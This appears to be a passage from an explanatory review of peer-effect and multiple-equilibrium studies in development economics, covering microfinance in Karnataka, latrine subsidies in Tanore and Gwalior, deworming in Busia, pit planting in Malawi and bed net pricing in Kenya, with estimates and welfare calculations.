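Sánchez-Becerra (2019), in *The Network Propensity Score*, compared households with similar wealth, caste and number of friends but different shares of leaders among those friends. Being a leader raised the probability of taking a loan by 9.6 points. Going from no leader friends to only leader friends raised it by 9.2 points, with a standard error of 9.1, so the effect could be zero or as large as 27 points. For a household with ten friends, one more leader among them would add about one point. The 9.2-point estimate measures the effect of having friends whom BSS had briefed, rather than friends who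 borrowed, so it is evidence about the spread of information more than about *b*. It is also too imprecise to rule out an effect of friends.

Peng (2019), in *Heterogeneous Endogenous Effects in Networks*, modelled borrowing as an equilibrium but let influence differ between households, with some having none. Ties through visiting and borrowing money transmitted influence much better than ties through praying together or medical help. Agricultural workers, pre-school teachers and small business owners tended to influence others, while tailors, barbers and hotel workers did not, though they were well connected. If Peng is right, an interaction coefficient for the whole village averages over a few influential households and many that have no influence.

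All these studies depend on an incomplete map of contacts, since about half the households did not answer the questions about ties. People also forget friends, or name someone who would not name them. To account for such errors, *Estimating Social Network Models with Link Misclassification* (2025) treats two of the survey's measures as error-prone measurements of one true network and estimates peer effects from both together.

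### Repaying together

Under joint liability, other group members' behaviour matters more after the loan is made than before. Li, Liu and Deininger (*How Important Are Endogenous Peer Effects in Group Lending?*, 2013) modelled repayment in an Indian lending programme as a game in which each member decides based on what she expects the others to do. They estimated that a member is about 15 percentage points more likely to repay in full if all the others do than if none does.

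Emily Breza studied a 2006 mass default in Krishna district, Andhra Pradesh, that followed a conflict between local officials and lenders. Borrowers with few payments left on their 50-week loans had more reason to finish, because finishing would qualify them for a new loan. Breza used the timing of a borrower's peers' loans, which had nothing to do with the borrower's own circumstances, to isolate the peers' influence. A borrower was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to repay if her peers all repaid than if they all defaulted.

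These effects are too small to produce self-fulfilling default in the baseline model. Under the logit curve, a group can have several equilibria only if its members' probability of repaying rises by at least 76 points as the expected share of repayers goes from 0 to 1. The rise is 76 points at the threshold, where *a* is −2 and *b* is 4. Small groups whose members watch one another pay each week are a partial exception, because they can have several possible outcomes even when members influence one another less. A mass default such as Krishna's may therefore have been caused more by the shock that every borrower faced than by borrowers' expectations about one another.

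### Could a village be stuck at low take-up?

The spread of take-up across the 43 villages makes an interaction as strong as *b* = 6 unlikely. At that strength, as calculated earlier, no village could settle between 21% and 79%. But if village rates roughly follow a bell curve with an average of 18.5% and a standard deviation of 8.4 points, about 16 of the 43 villages were between 21% and 50%. Differences within villages weaken this evidence.

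A weaker interaction is harder to exclude. If *b* were 5, the forbidden range would start at 28% and contain about six villages. If *b* were 4.5, it would start at 33% and contain only one or two. With *b* at 5, a village at 18.5% would have a second stable equilibrium at about 88%, beyond a tipping point at 40%. All 43 villages could in principle be stuck at the low equilibrium, and it would be impossible to tell from their take-up rates alone.

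Chadha's estimates are evidence against multiple equilibria, but they don't test for them, because Chadha's proofs assume a single equilibrium. Chadha could only check the fitted model. For all 29 villages together, the calculation reached the same take-up rates whether it started from the belief that nobody would borrow or the belief that everybody would. The single-equilibrium assumption fails in some of the caste and wealth groups, where the estimated interactions are much stronger, and Chadha thinks that several equilibria probably exist there. The estimates for those groups are also the least reliable. Lambotte's conditions likewise keep the interaction below the level at which a second equilibrium could appear.

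More observations from the same survey would not resolve this. Nobody asked the women how many of their neighbours they expected to join, and BSS did not randomly vary how many women in each village received an incentive. The leaders' position in the network is the closest thing to random variation, since it changed take-up for reasons unrelated to the demand for loans. But comparing villages with more and less central leaders cannot isolate *b*, because the leaders' position affected both how many of a household's neighbours joined and whether the household itself had heard about the loans.

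The rule that five women must borrow together is the most obvious source of complementarity, but it is probably too weak to keep a whole village at low take-up. Five borrowers are about 2% of a village of 223 households, and 18.5% take-up is enough for eight groups. A woman may still stay out because she cannot find four partners she trusts, but that depends on her own friends and relatives, and hardly at all on whether village take-up is 10% or 30%.

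## What has been found about latrines, deworming and farm technology?

In Tanore, Bangladesh, researchers randomly varied how many people in each neighbourhood had a reason to get a latrine. Nobody in Karnataka did the same for women's reasons to borrow. *Encouraging sanitation investment in the developing world* (Guiteras, Levinsohn and Mobarak, 2015) reports the results from the trial's 380 neighbourhoods. The same three economists later used the trial to estimate *b*.

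### The latrine trial

The trial compared four programmes with a control group of 66 neighbourhoods. One was a motivation campaign lasting several days, in which the whole neighbourhood met to discuss the dangers of open defecation. It followed Community-Led Total Sanitation, a method used in more than 60 countries. Another programme trained a local resident to advise people on where to buy a latrine, how to judge its quality and how to install it. The other two added subsidies to the campaign, one with the adviser and one without.

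The programmes ran in 2012, and surveyors returned in 2013. The table shows the change in access to a hygienic latrine (one that safely confines waste) relative to the control group. It covers the poorest three quarters of households, who could apply for subsidies.

| Programme | Neighbourhoods | Change in access (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign only | 49 | −0.6 (could be chance) |
| Adviser only | 34 | +3.0 (could be chance) |
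| Campaign and subsidies | 115 | +14.3 |
| Campaign, subsidies and adviser | 116 | about +14 |

The campaign's failure is relevant to whether there are multiple equilibria. If these neighbourhoods had been stuck at a low equilibrium, a meeting of all residents might have changed everyone's expectations at once and tipped some neighbourhoods into a high one. The average shows no sign of this. The evidence is indirect, though, because the researchers did not report what level of take-up households expected before and after the meetings.

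The subsidy was a voucher that cut the price of latrine parts by 75%, from $48 to $12 for the most popular model. Winners still paid $7 to $10 for transport and installation. Households won vouchers in public lotteries, and the researchers randomly set the share of winners in each neighbourhood at about 25%, 50% or 75%. The next table compares hygienic latrine ownership with that in neighbourhoods that had only the campaign.

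| Share of eligible households with vouchers | Winners (percentage points) | Losers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +13.7 | +0.9 (could be chance) |
| 50% | +20.9 | +2.7 (could be chance) |
| 75% | +20.4 | +6.9 |

Households that lost the lottery faced the full price everywhere, so the extra latrines they built in neighbourhoods where 75% of eligible households had vouchers must be an effect of their neighbours' vouchers. The rate of open defecation they reported there was also about 8 percentage points lower than in the control group. The richest quarter of households, who could not enter the lottery, also built more latrines when more of their poorer neighbours had vouchers.

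The share at which the influence is strongest is less clear. Nearly all the gain for winners comes from raising the share from 25% to 50%, while most of the gain for losers comes from raising it from 50% to 75%. Guiteras and colleagues recommend finding the share at which the social multiplier is largest, but that share seems to differ between winners and losers.

### An estimate of *b*

Mobarak and colleagues fitted a logit model in which a household's index depends on the logarithm of the price it faces, whether it owns farmland, the neighbourhood's population density, and the neighbourhood's take-up rate, whose coefficient is *b*. A second lottery, for iron roofing sheets worth about $15, gave them more variation in price. They also placed an employee at each mason's shop and agreed fixed prices with all 11 masons in the area, which rules out price changes as an explanation for the neighbours'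 influence.

The estimation has two steps. The first is a logit of each household's choice on its price and land, with a separate intercept for each neighbourhood. The second is a regression of those intercepts on take-up, using the randomised share of vouchers as the instrument.

The preferred estimate of *b* is 1.39, with a standard error of 0.42, and the other versions of the model give values between 1.24 and 1.31. At the average take-up of one third, this implies a social multiplier of about 1.4.

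Mobarak and colleagues accept that strong enough influence could produce several equilibria, but they see no evidence of them in their data. In fact, the fitted model has exactly one equilibrium in each neighbourhood, because the estimate of *b* is six standard errors below 4. Differences in land and price between households don't change this, because the slope of the neighbourhood's curve is an average of the households' slopes, none of which can exceed *b*/4, or 0.35.

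This makes one of their conclusions puzzling. They write that a coordination failure can keep open defecation the norm even where everyone would be better off if they all built latrines at full price, and that subsidies can help people coordinate. Households may well build too few latrines because they ignore the benefit to their neighbours. But with *b* at 1.39, there is no better equilibrium at the same price, so changing households' expectations would have no lasting effect.

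The trial's figures are a reason for some caution about 1.39. Take-up among eligible households was 24.0% without subsidies, and 33.5%, 40.4% and 42.0% at the three voucher shares. Dividing the rise in the losers' logit by the rise in take-up, relative to places without subsidies, gives a *b* of roughly 0.5, 0.9 and 1.9 at the three shares. Comparing only the 25% and 75% neighbourhoods gives about 3.5 for losers and 3.3 for winners. The last two figures have a margin of error of at least 2.5 either way, so they are compatible with 1.39 but also with a value above 4.

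One possible reason for the difference is that losing a lottery discourages people or leads them to wait for the next one. That would lower the losers' take-up in every subsidised neighbourhood and hide part of the neighbours' influence in any comparison with places that had no lottery. The fitted model also predicts too little take-up. When Mobarak and colleagues simulated the three voucher shares in villages without subsidies, it gave 30.0%, 34.9% and 39.8%. The first step also had to drop 11 neighbourhoods where every household owned a latrine, the ones most likely to be at a high equilibrium if one exists. Multiple equilibria in Tanore therefore seem unlikely, but the trial can't rule them out.

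### Few large subsidies or many small ones?

Mobarak and colleagues used the model to compare ways of subsidising latrines. Giving 4,000 taka (about $50) to a quarter of households raises take-up more than giving 2,000 taka to half of them or 1,000 to all. But winners are more likely to use larger vouchers, so the concentrated plan costs more. If the three plans have to cost the same, each winner gets only 2,105 taka when a quarter of households are subsidised and 1,479 when half are. The ranking then reverses, and small subsidies for everybody do best in most neighbourhoods.

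The same reversal occurs when a planner chooses between concentrating money in a few neighbourhoods and spreading it over many. Mobarak and colleagues attribute it to the size of the price effect compared with the neighbours' influence. Unlike the example village with *b* = 6, these neighbourhoods have no tipping point in the fitted model, so a big push brings no extra gain. A programme that is expensive to launch in each new neighbourhood may still do better to concentrate its money.

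The simulations also support subsidising landless households, who respond more to price, and densely populated neighbourhoods. Both results hold mainly because of how households respond to their own circumstances. The researchers ran another experiment to test whether some households also influence others more. They asked every household whom it visited most and whom it would ask to settle a dispute. In 123 of the 225 subsidised neighbourhoods, they then gave the households named most often a better chance in the lottery.

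They expected these well-connected winners to bring in more of their neighbours, but found no such effect. Raising the voucher share from 25% to 75% increased ownership by 10.0 points (standard error 4.0) where the lottery was neutral, and by 4.0 points (standard error 3.2) where it favoured the well connected. The gap of 6 points could easily be chance. The random results of the lottery also let them see whose vouchers mattered to each household:

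| Contacts who won vouchers | Change in a household's index if all won instead of none | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| People it asks about new products | +0.23 | 0.12 |
| People it asks to settle disputes | −0.20 | 0.11 |
| Parents of its children's playmates | +0.05 | 0.09 |

Mobarak and colleagues conclude that people learn from neighbours with technical knowledge, and that they feel ashamed when poorer or less respected neighbours stop defecating in the fields before they do. The researchers acknowledge that they thought of the shame explanation after seeing the results. The figure for playmates' parents counts against the idea that latrines become more useful to a family as its children's surroundings get cleaner, although playmates are a rough measure of exposure to germs.

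These effects are modest: at one third take-up, an index change of 0.23 changes take-up by about 5 percentage points. They still imply different strategies for a lender and a latrine charity. In Karnataka, well-placed leaders spread news of a loan that few people had heard of. In Tanore, everyone knew what a latrine was, so neighbours had little to gain from hearing about it from a leader.

### Latrines in India, with several equilibria allowed

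Gautam (2017), in *Household (Under) Adoption of Sanitation*, allowed for more than one equilibrium. The study followed 1,451 households in 42 groups of villages around Gwalior, in central India, where latrine coverage rose from 41% to 61% between surveys in 2009–10 and 2012–13. In the model, households decide each period how much to save and whether to build a latrine. They may be unable to borrow, and they gain more from a latrine when others build.

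To forecast a policy's effect, Gautam solves for the highest and lowest equilibria and reports the range between them. Complementarity puts the equilibria in order, so all the others lie within this range. The method doesn't require assuming which equilibrium villagers choose, but the forecast can be very wide, as with the 8% and 94% in the earlier example.

For Gwalior, Gautam valued a subsidy's benefit to households whose own choice it did not directly affect at between 3,181 and 6,253 rupees, a narrower but still considerable range. The gap between the two figures suggests that at least some villages in the fitted model had more than one equilibrium. Subsidies were generally more cost-effective than loans because they set off more feedback, but loans did as well or slightly better in villages with almost no latrines. The Brock-Durlauf model gives a reason to expect this, since feedback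 is weak where few households are close to indifferent about having a latrine.

These results depend on more assumptions than the Tanore estimates do. Gautam had no lottery, and the surveys come from two points in time, so the estimated strength of the interaction depends on the structure of the model and on differences between villages.

### Deworming: bad news from friends

Children catch intestinal worms from soil and water that infected people have contaminated, so a child who takes deworming drugs also protects others. Kremer and Miguel, in *The Illusion of Sustainability* (2007), studied a project in 75 primary schools in Busia, western Kenya, where over 90% of pupils had worms. A charity offered free drugs at 25 schools from 1998, at another 25 from 1999 and at the last 25 from 2001, with the order decided at random.

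In 2001 Kremer and Miguel asked families about their social contacts. According to J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, the questionnaire covered the friends and relatives people spoke with most. They then counted each family's links to schools that had received the deworming drugs early. Two families with the same number of contacts could differ in this count by chance.

Families with more links to early schools were less likely to have their children treated, and more likely to say that the drugs were "not effective". Links through friends of friends had the same effect. A comparison that ignored the random order of the schools gave the opposite result, with children seeming more likely to take the drugs if their families had more contact with people who had recently encountered them. This is presumably because families with similar attitudes know one another.

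Kremer and Miguel think people learned how little a family gains from treating its own child. About three quarters of the benefit goes to others, the benefit to the child comes slowly, and the drugs can cause stomach ache or vomiting for a day. Better-educated families, who had begun with the highest hopes, reacted most strongly to what they learned. Families also placed little value on the drugs, since a fee averaging about $0.30 per child cut take-up by 80%.

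Kremer and Miguel's theory of deworming includes imitation, learning how to use the drugs, learning what they are worth, and the effect of neighbours' treatment on infection. In this theory, once a few people have tried the drugs, further temporary subsidies change long-run take-up only if people imitate one another. Learning alone can't sustain two different long-run levels of take-up, because everybody eventually learns what the drugs are worth. Kremer and Miguel found little sign of imitation, and concluded that a one-off campaign would not move the district to a lasting high level of treatment.

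### Deworming: pupils follow pupils like themselves

Volpe used the first two years of the same project to study pupils' choices after their parents or community had agreed to treatment. The reference group is the school, which had over 400 pupils on average. About three quarters of the pupils offered the drugs took them in a given year. Volpe separated girls up to 13, boys up to 13 and older boys. There is no group of older girls because the charity did not treat them, for fear of birth defects.

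Comparing groups within a school removes everything that affects all its pupils equally, but it can estimate only differences between coefficients. The table shows how much more each group's expected take-up influenced its own members than it influenced another group. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Whose take-up | Extra influence on | Compared with | Fewest controls | All controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
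| Younger girls | Younger girls | Younger boys | 8.3 (2.5) | 12.3 (5.0) |
| Younger boys | Younger boys | Younger girls | 9.4 (2.9) | 15.6 (5.2) |
| Younger girls | Younger girls | Older boys | 5.6 (2.8) | 7.8 (3.9) |
| Older boys | Older boys | Younger girls | 4.8 (0.6) | 2.5 (1.4) |
| Younger boys | Younger boys | Older boys | 9.3 (3.1) | 9.3 (6.5) |
| Older boys | Older boys | Younger boys | 4.9 (0.5) | 3.1 (1.0) |

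In the first row, if pupils expect 10 points more take-up among younger girls, the girls' own index rises by about 1.2 more than the younger boys', with a margin of error from about 0.3 to 2.2. Volpe reads the pattern as imitation within groups. If pupils only wanted to benefit from others' treatment without taking the drugs themselves, the sex of those others should matter less.

Taken at face value, the estimated influences are strong enough that several equilibria are possible. A difference of 12.3 between two coefficients means that at least one of them is 6 or more in absolute size, which is above the limit of 4 within which a single equilibrium is guaranteed. Volpe does not report how many equilibria the schools had, and the method does not require that number.

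However, the estimates may not measure imitation at all, because the objection to Volpe's results for Tennessee classrooms applies here too. If some schools suit girls better and others suit boys better, perhaps because of who hands out the pills, then at 75% take-up the regression would give roughly 5.3 or more in every row of the table, even if pupils ignored one another. Most estimates with the fewest controls are close to that. Volpe again found no sign that the coefficients varied with recorded features, such as a school's infection rate, but this test could not detect variation with unrecorded features.

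### How one project can give opposite signs

Both studies could be right. Kremer and Miguel measured what happened when a family's contacts elsewhere had already been offered the drugs, which changes what the family knows. Volpe looked at how pupils responded to the choices they expected from schoolmates in the same year. A mother can hear from her cousin that the drugs do little, while her daughter takes them because the other girls in her class do.

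In the model, the cousin's news lowers *a*, and the classmates act through *b*. A positive *b* makes the bad news reduce take-up further. Suppose take-up in a school is 75%, and news reaching every family lowers *a* by 0.3. If pupils ignored one another, take-up would fall to 69%. With *b* = 2, it would fall to 64% because of the social multiplier. A researcher who saw only that exposure reduces take-up might wrongly conclude that pupils want to differ from one another.

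Contacts' treatment can also lower take-up by reducing infection, which leaves a family with less to gain from the drugs. This negative payoff effect would reduce *b* itself, but neither study isolates it. Volpe's differences would stay the same if every coefficient were lower by the same amount, so the overall response to schoolmates could still be negative.

### Farmers who need to hear it twice

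Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021), in *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, worked with Malawi's agriculture ministry in 200 villages. The ministry wanted farmers to plant maize in shallow pits that hold water and fertiliser, instead of on ridges. Only 9 of 4,004 farmers had done this before the project, although it raised yields by 44% for the farmers the ministry trained.

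Government advisers trained two farmers in each village, and the experiment varied how the researchers or the advisers picked them. It was based on the idea that farmers adopt only once they have a threshold number of informed contacts. If one is enough, a good plan is to train one farmer in the middle of the village's social network and another far from the centre. If farmers need two, the trained pair should share many contacts, because a farmer who knows only one of them learns too little to act.

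The researchers mapped who talked to whom about farming and chose the best pair under each assumption. In a third group of villages, they assumed that farmers needed two contacts but used the distance between houses in place of the map. In the fourth group, advisers chose the pair as usual.

| How the pair was chosen | Villages where another farmer adopted, year 2 | Villages where another farmer adopted, year 3 | Adoption rate, year 3 |
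|---|---|---|---|
| Two central farmers | 67% | 85% | 11.1% |
| One central, one distant | 58% | 73% | 8.1% |
| Farmers near many houses | 53% | 73% | 8.8% |
| Advisers' usual choice | 42% | 54% | 7.5% |

Choosing two central farmers made it much more likely that the method spread at all. The estimated effect on the adoption rate was 3.6 percentage points in both years, but the third-year estimate comes from fewer villages and could be due to chance. Comparing the first two rows would test the threshold most directly, but the differences between them are not statistically significant in any column. The evidence from individual farmers is better. Those who knew both trained farmers were more likely to learn about pits and adopt them than those who knew only one, holding their position in the network constant.

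Many villages also had no adopters. If each of 24 surveyed farmers had adopted independently with a probability of 7.5%, about 15% of villages would have had none, but in the third year 46% of the villages where advisers chose the farmers to train had none. Differences in soil could explain some of the excess. Infrequent conversation probably does not, because about 18% of farmers discussed the pits with a trained farmer each year. Beaman and colleagues calculate that this is enough for news to spread widely if farmers need only one contact.

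This is evidence for learning. A neighbour's pits do not obviously make a farmer's own pits more productive, and in the theory that Beaman and colleagues use, the threshold is the number of contacts who must know about the method, whether or not they use it. The training also had its largest effects where people knew least beforehand, and among farmers whose land suited the pits. Beaman and colleagues warn that it is hard to separate a threshold from other reasons choosing several central farmers might help.

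In a village where the method never spreads, farmers need a second person who can explain the pits. The village looks like one at a low equilibrium, but promising its farmers that everyone else will dig pits would not help. The threshold also does not produce a high equilibrium that rests on expectations, because farmers who have learned that the pits work have no reason to stop using them if their neighbours stop.

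### The studies side by side

The table compares these results with those of the two main microfinance studies. Effect sizes are on the logit scale, where multiple equilibria require a coefficient above 4 if all households respond alike.

| Setting | Source of variation | Sign and size of the interaction | More than one equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Karnataka (Banerjee and colleagues) | Position of the first people informed; spread of news through a mapped network | −0.20 (0.15), after allowing for the spread of news | Not tested |
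| Loans, Karnataka (Chadha) | Choices of contacts in the same network, no experiment | Positive, about 2.4 for a household with average contacts | Assumed away in the proofs; one found in the fitted model for all villages together |
| Latrines, Tanore (Mobarak and colleagues) | Randomised prices and voucher shares | Positive, 1.39 (0.42) | Allowed; no evidence found |
| Latrines, Gwalior (Gautam) | Two surveys of the same households, no experiment | Positive; size not comparable | Allowed; forecasts give a range from the lowest to the highest |
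| Deworming, Busia (Kremer and Miguel) | Random order in which contacts' schools received drugs | Negative effect of contacts' exposure; *b* not estimated | Judged unlikely, because imitation seemed weak |
| Deworming, Busia (Volpe) | Differences between groups of pupils in the same school | Own group's influence greater by 2.5 to 15.6; overall sign unknown | Allowed; number not reported |
| Pit planting, Malawi (Beaman and colleagues) | Randomised method of choosing whom to train | Positive effect of informed contacts; *b* not estimated | Not tested; adoption can stall for lack of information |

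## Does higher take-up make villagers better off, and can choices show it?

Most of the studies so far measure a programme's success by how many people take it up. Chadha's planner pays the households that raise borrowing the most, and Mobarak and colleagues compare subsidies by how much they increase latrine ownership. Higher take-up is worth little unless villagers benefit, and in the Brock-Durlauf model it can leave them better or worse off.

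### Which equilibrium is better

In their 2001 paper, Brock and Durlauf compared equilibria by the utility a household expects before it knows its own taste. The better equilibrium is the one on the side that the private lean, h, favours. If h is zero, the two are equally good.

In the example village, with *a* = −3.2 and *b* = 6, h is slightly negative, so 5% take-up is better than 90%, but only by about 0.17 index units per household.

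The ranking is an average, and many households disagree with it. On the index scale, the conformity penalty is (*b*/2)(1 − *p*)² for a household that adopts and (*b*/2)*p*² for one that doesn't. A family that badly wants a latrine builds one in either equilibrium. Its penalty is about 2.7 at 5% take-up and almost zero at 90%. Across all tastes, about 44% of households would rather live in the village with 90% take-up.

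### What a planner would choose

Suppose a planner knows every household's taste and chooses the adopters to maximize average utility. Unlike a household, the planner considers how each adoption affects everyone else.

Under the conformity penalty, these effects on others cancel. One more latrine moves the village average towards the families that have one and away from those that don't. A share *p* of families have a latrine and each gains in proportion to 1 − *p*, while the remaining 1 − *p* each lose in proportion to *p*, so total gains equal total losses. The planner therefore faces the same condition as the households, *p* = F(*a + b p*), and the planner's choice is already an equilibrium. It is the best of the equilibria, so a village may still need help to get there, but once there it needs no subsidy.

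Brock and Durlauf also considered proportional spillovers, in which Jωm replaces the penalty. A household then gains from siding with the majority, and gains more when the majority is larger. The two forms differ only by −(J/2)(1 + m²), which no household can change by its own choice, so households behave identically under both.

The planner does not. With proportional spillovers, the interaction is worth Jm² to the average household, and this changes at the rate 2Jm as m changes. Each household responds only to Jm, because it ignores what its choice is worth to the others. People therefore respond too weakly to one another, and to match the planner's choice the interaction term would have to double:

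m = tanh(βh + 2βJm)

In the example village, this planner would want 0.2% of households to adopt instead of 5.3%, because the few families that build make everyone else slightly worse off by breaking the village's near-unanimity.

Both forms treat adopters and non-adopters symmetrically, which is a strong assumption. The benefit of others' adoption might go entirely to adopters, as with telephones, which are useless until other people have them. Or the harm might fall entirely on non-adopters, as with bed nets that divert mosquitoes to households without them. The table gives the results for the example village in all four cases.

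| Effect of others' adoption | Utility at 90% take-up minus utility at 5% | Planner's take-up rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity penalty | −0.17 | 5.3% |
| Proportional spillovers | −0.29 | 0.2% |
| Adopters gain, others unaffected | +2.25 | nearly 100% |
| Non-adopters lose, adopters unaffected | −2.83 | nearly 0% |

Households in all four villages act on the same index, −3.2 + 6*p*, and have the same three equilibria. Brock and Durlauf's ranking holds in the first two rows. In the third, utility can only rise with take-up, so the highest equilibrium is the best whatever the private payoffs are. In the fourth, utility falls as take-up rises, even though every household becomes keener to adopt. Households buy partly to escape the harm that other households' purchases do, and the village would be better off if nobody bought.

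### What choices leave out

Bhattacharya and colleagues turned this ambiguity into a general result. Let b₁ be the effect of the expected take-up rate on the value of buying, and b₀ its effect on the value of not buying. A household compares the two options, so the interaction coefficient is the difference:

*b* = b₁ − b₀

Since b₁ = *b* + b₀, every household receives b₀*p* whether or not it buys, and an additional *b p* if it does. Of these two amounts, only *b p* affects its decision. The b₀*p* term is a spillover without complementarity, like the benefit to everyone when a neighbour's latrine makes the pond cleaner. It can be large, and either positive or negative, but we can't infer it from purchases.

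Ordinary studies of demand avoid this problem by setting the value of not buying to zero. That is harmless when a subsidy changes only the price, because households that don't buy are unaffected. Here a subsidy also changes how many neighbours buy, which may make households that don't buy better or worse off. The problem remains even if the researcher knows the distribution of tastes, the village has a single equilibrium and the lottery assigned prices perfectly at random.

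The same data are enough to forecast take-up. The equilibrium before and after a subsidy depends on b₁ and b₀ only through *b*, so a researcher can predict how many nets people will buy without knowing whether the purchases make them better off.

### One subsidy, four verdicts

An invented village shows how much can depend on b₀. Its households follow the logit curve with *a* = −2.4 at full price and *b* = 2, and every 100 shillings off the price adds 1 to the index. At full price, 10% of households buy a net. A charity then gives half the households, chosen by lottery, a 200-shilling discount. Now 59% of the winners and 16% of the losers buy, and overall take-up rises to 37%.

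The next table gives the average gain in shillings. Economists measure this by the compensating variation, the payment that would return a household to its utility before the policy, with the sign reversed so that a gain is positive. The last column gives the deadweight loss, which is the charity's spending on discounts (59 shillings per household in the village) minus the villagers' gain.

| b₁ | b₀ | Winners | Losers | Whole village | Deadweight loss |
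|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | +78 | +7 | +42 | 16 |
| 1 | −1 | +50 | −20 | +15 | 44 |
| 0 | −2 | +23 | −48 | −12 | 71 |
| 4 | 2 | +132 | +62 | +97 | −38 |

In the third row, the charity spends 59 shillings per household and leaves the average villager worse off. In the fourth row, non-buyers also benefit from their neighbours' nets, and the subsidy is worth more than it costs. At any given price, all four villages buy the same number of nets.

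Losers face the same price as before, so any effect on them comes from their neighbours. A model without interaction implies that their gain is exactly zero, which would be true only by coincidence.

### Bounds on the gain

Since choices can't give a single figure, Bhattacharya and colleagues calculate a range. Suppose first that neighbours' purchases never make buying less attractive or staying out more attractive, so b₁ ≥ 0 and b₀ ≤ 0. Then b₁ lies between 0 and *b*. The gain is largest when b₁ = *b* (the table's first row) and smallest when b₁ = 0 (the third row).

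If a shilling is worth the same to buyers and non-buyers, the width of the range has a simple formula. Let k be the fall in the index when the price rises by one shilling. Moving from one end of the range to the other takes *b* times the change in take-up away from every household, whatever it chooses. In money, that is

*b* × (change in take-up)/k

In the invented village this comes to 2 × 0.273/0.01, or 55 shillings. A stronger interaction or a more effective subsidy widens the range, so welfare is most uncertain where the interaction matters most. The formulas of Bhattacharya and colleagues also cover the case in which a household values money differently depending on whether it buys. If a village has several equilibria, a researcher has to repeat the calculation for each possible outcome and report all the ranges.

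The result changes if b₀ may be positive. Data with *b* = 2 fit b₁ = 4 and b₀ = 2 as well as they fit b₁ = 40 and b₀ = 38, and the gain grows without limit as b₁ and b₀ rise together. In a 2019 draft, Bhattacharya and colleagues ruled out a positive b₀ by assuming that villagers see no overall health benefit from their neighbours' nets. The published paper allows a positive b₀, so the possible gain has a lower bound but no upper bound.

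A researcher can get a single figure by assuming a special case, such as b₀ = 0 or the symmetric b₁ = −b₀ that Brock and Durlauf used for their welfare ranking. These assumptions can't be tested with choice data. Bhattacharya and colleagues suspect that Gautam made one of them without stating it when estimating what sanitation subsidies are worth. If so, the range that Gautam reported for Gwalior reflects several possible equilibria but not the uncertainty about whether that assumption holds.

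### The Kenyan bed nets

Bhattacharya and colleagues applied the method to a 2007 pricing experiment in eleven villages in western Kenya, where malaria spreads all year. Researchers used school registers to list 150 to 200 households in each village, and drew a price at random for each household. The 22 prices ranged from zero to 300 shillings. An interviewer visited each household, asked about its circumstances, and left a voucher for one long-lasting insecticide-treated net at the price drawn. The household had three months to use the voucher at a local shop. The researchers counted purchases from the vouchers and a follow-up survey.

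J-PAL reports that in western Kenya nearly everyone took a bed net when it was almost free, while about 30% did when it cost 100 shillings.

In the model, purchases depend on price, wealth, children under ten, the education of the oldest woman in the household, recent malaria in the village and the village's take-up rate. About a fifth of each village's households were not on the list and could not buy this kind of net, so Bhattacharya and colleagues scaled the take-up rate down so that it applied to the whole village.

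The probit estimate of *b* is 2.2, below the probit threshold of 2.51 for multiple equilibria. The main results use a correction for unrecorded village effects. As a further check, Bhattacharya and colleagues solved the fitted model for each village and found only one equilibrium in each.

However, the estimate is 88% of the threshold. In simulations with ten villages of 250 households and a true *b* of 2, estimates were typically off by 0.77. An error half that size could produce this estimate even if the true *b* were above the threshold.

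### What a subsidy for poorer households would do

Bhattacharya and colleagues then considered a subsidy that the experiment did not include. Households with wealth below some limit would pay 50 shillings and everybody else 250. They varied the limit and predicted take-up with and without the interaction. The model without the interaction in effect gives every household the same average number of buying neighbours, whatever the size of the programme. It therefore predicts too many purchases when few households qualify and too few when many do.

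Bhattacharya, Dupas and Kanaya, in *Estimating the Impact of Means-tested Subsidies under Treatment Externalities*, had found the same pattern in these data. Predicted use rose faster and faster as the subsidy reached more households, while a model that ignored neighbours predicted an almost linear relationship.

The welfare calculation sets the wealth limit for the subsidy at 8,000 shillings, and 27% of households fall below it. If everyone had to pay 250 shillings, hardly anyone would buy. With the subsidy, predicted take-up is around 15% in nine of the villages and higher in the other two. Among ineligible households, which still pay 250 shillings, the influence of neighbours nearly doubles purchases. This is about what the estimate of *b* implies. A rise of 13 percentage points in take-up adds 0.29 to the probit index, which is enough to raise a purchase rate of 2% to nearly 4%.

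Without spillovers, the subsidy is worth 52.6 shillings to the average eligible household and nothing to the others, or about 14 shillings per household in the village. With spillovers, and with b₁ at least zero and b₀ at most zero, the eligible households' gain becomes a range. Ineligible households may lose a great deal, or gain only slightly because few of them buy nets. The net effect on the village could be positive or negative, and the deadweight loss is just as uncertain. If neighbours' nets instead benefit non-buyers, nobody loses and the deadweight loss can be negative, meaning the subsidy makes the village more efficient.

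As a rough calculation, suppose that 2% of households would buy at 250 shillings. A gain of 52.6 shillings for eligible households then implies that each shilling off the price adds about 0.0125 to the index. At *b* = 2.2, a 13-point rise in take-up shifts the index as much as a price cut of about 23 shillings. If this effect is entirely a loss to non-buyers, the average ineligible household loses about 22 shillings. There are nearly three ineligible households for every eligible one, so the village ends up about 4 shillings per household worse off. If the effect is entirely a gain to buyers, the village gains about 19 shillings per household. This range includes both zero and the gain of 14 shillings calculated without neighbours' effects.

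These losses and gains are the ones households perceive. Bhattacharya and colleagues note that, according to medical research, more nets in a village mean less malaria for everyone, including people without a net. But a family may fear that its neighbours' nets are driving mosquitoes to its home, without knowing that they are less likely to carry the parasite. In the model, this family would be worse off, although its children were less likely to fall ill. A health ministry would probably give more weight to the illness than to the fear.

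### What other data would narrow the range

A lottery that varies the share of each village with vouchers, as in Tanore, can estimate *b* more precisely and remove the influence of village effects, but b₁ could still be anywhere from 0 to *b*. The Tanore estimate of 1.39 therefore doesn't show whether families that lost the latrine lottery were worse off because their neighbours had won. If the losing families who built latrines did so out of shame, those who still couldn't afford one probably suffered from the programme, but they may have gained if the neighbourhood became cleaner.

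Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest asking people why they bought. Their account of the bed nets shows how the answers would help. Let g be the combined strength of conformity and learning, which they assume raises the value of buying and lowers the value of not buying equally. Let r be the perceived effect of neighbours' nets on a household without one, which is negative if people fear diverted mosquitoes. A household with a net is protected anyway. Then

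b₁ = g, b₀ = r − g, and *b* = 2g − r

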